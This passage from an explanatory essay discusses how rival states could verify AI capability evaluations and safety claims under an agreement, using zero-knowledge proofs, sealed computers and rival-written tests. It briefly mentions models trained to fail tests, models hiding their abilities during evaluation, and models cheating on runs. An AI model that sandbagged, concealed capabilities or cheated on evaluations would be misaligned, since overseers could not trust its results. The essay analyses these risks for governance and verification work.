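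This worst case assumes test results that follow no pattern, so some real tests may allow a private check. But it is directly relevant to evaluations for biological weapons, where an expert may have to judge whether a model's advice would work. Chiesa and colleagues also found that if the expert digitally signs each judgement, the state can prove in zero knowledge that it holds signed judgements supporting its claim. The expert still sees the model's answers, though, and the rival has to trust the expert to sign only honest judgements. These tests therefore still need a trusted third party, but in a smaller role.

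### A valid proof of a poor test

None of these designs improves the test itself. A proof that a model scored 35 is valid even if the developer gave the model broken tools or trained it to fail. MIRI says AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and expects testing to remain difficult unless progress slows.

Secrecy can make a poor test harder to notice. METR has people read suspicious runs to check whether a model cheated, and nobody can do that if the runs stay inside a sealed computer. An AI auditor on that computer could read them, but the two governments would then have to agree on which auditor to use.

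The best answer is probably to let the rival write the test. The rival could load its own questions, tools and elicitation methods into the sealed computer, and it would have good reason to try hard for a high score. It could test the model without seeing it or revealing its methods to the developer. The developer would first need to be sure that the rival's software couldn't hide extra information in the verdict. This is easier to check when the verdict is a single word sent on a fixed date.

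### Why doubts can grow anyway

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks these tools could make agreements on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley is more doubtful because he expects the technical and political problems to make each other worse.

He describes a feedback loop. A state fears what its rival could infer from monitoring data, so it supplies less. With less data, the rival is less sure that the state is complying. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement point to this doubt and demand stricter checks, which require more access and renew the state's fear. Better AI monitoring speeds up the loop and can make an agreement less likely, because software that finds violations can also find secrets in the data.

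Daley takes an example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A country can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. The method was real, but nobody was sure how practical it would be. Opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy and called the ban unverifiable, while supporters stressed the difficulty of digging the cavity and the consequences of getting caught. An opponent of an AI agreement could similarly argue that any model might be hiding its abilities during a test. That can happen, and no result from a sealed computer would rule it out completely.

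He suggests testing such doubts under rules both sides accept beforehand, with independent teams repeating the work. A trusted panel could publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are, but keep the evasion methods secret. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* adds that the two sides should agree in advance on how to escalate from one level of disclosure to the next. For example, a disputed verdict could lead to a second sealed test, and only after that to a third-party visit. Before signing, each state would then know the most it might have to reveal.

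Rivals have done this kind of technical work before they had a treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Bucknall and colleagues mention the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods during the Cold War. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for a 20-year programme and would start with short exercises, perhaps unofficial ones.

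The loop is a forecast, and Daley gives no example of an AI agreement that has failed this way. It also doesn't have to continue forever. The superpowers signed the INF treaty knowing that the sensor at the factory gate might miss some violations. They had to decide for themselves how much doubt to accept. Daley makes the same point about zero-knowledge proofs, which can limit what a rival learns but still leave that decision to governments.

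### Techniques that have to be taught

All five designs depend on the rival needing only an answer. A safety technique is different, because it helps the rival only if the rival's engineers can use it. A state with a better way to stop models from deceiving users could prove in zero knowledge that the method works on its own model. The proof would reassure the rival about that model but wouldn't help the rival fix its own.

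In principle, the state could apply the technique as a service. The rival would load its model into a sealed computer, the state would load its training program, and the rival would take back a safer model. But the rival could compare the model before and after, and might work out what the training had done. The rival would also be running a model that a foreign government had altered with a program it wasn't allowed to read.
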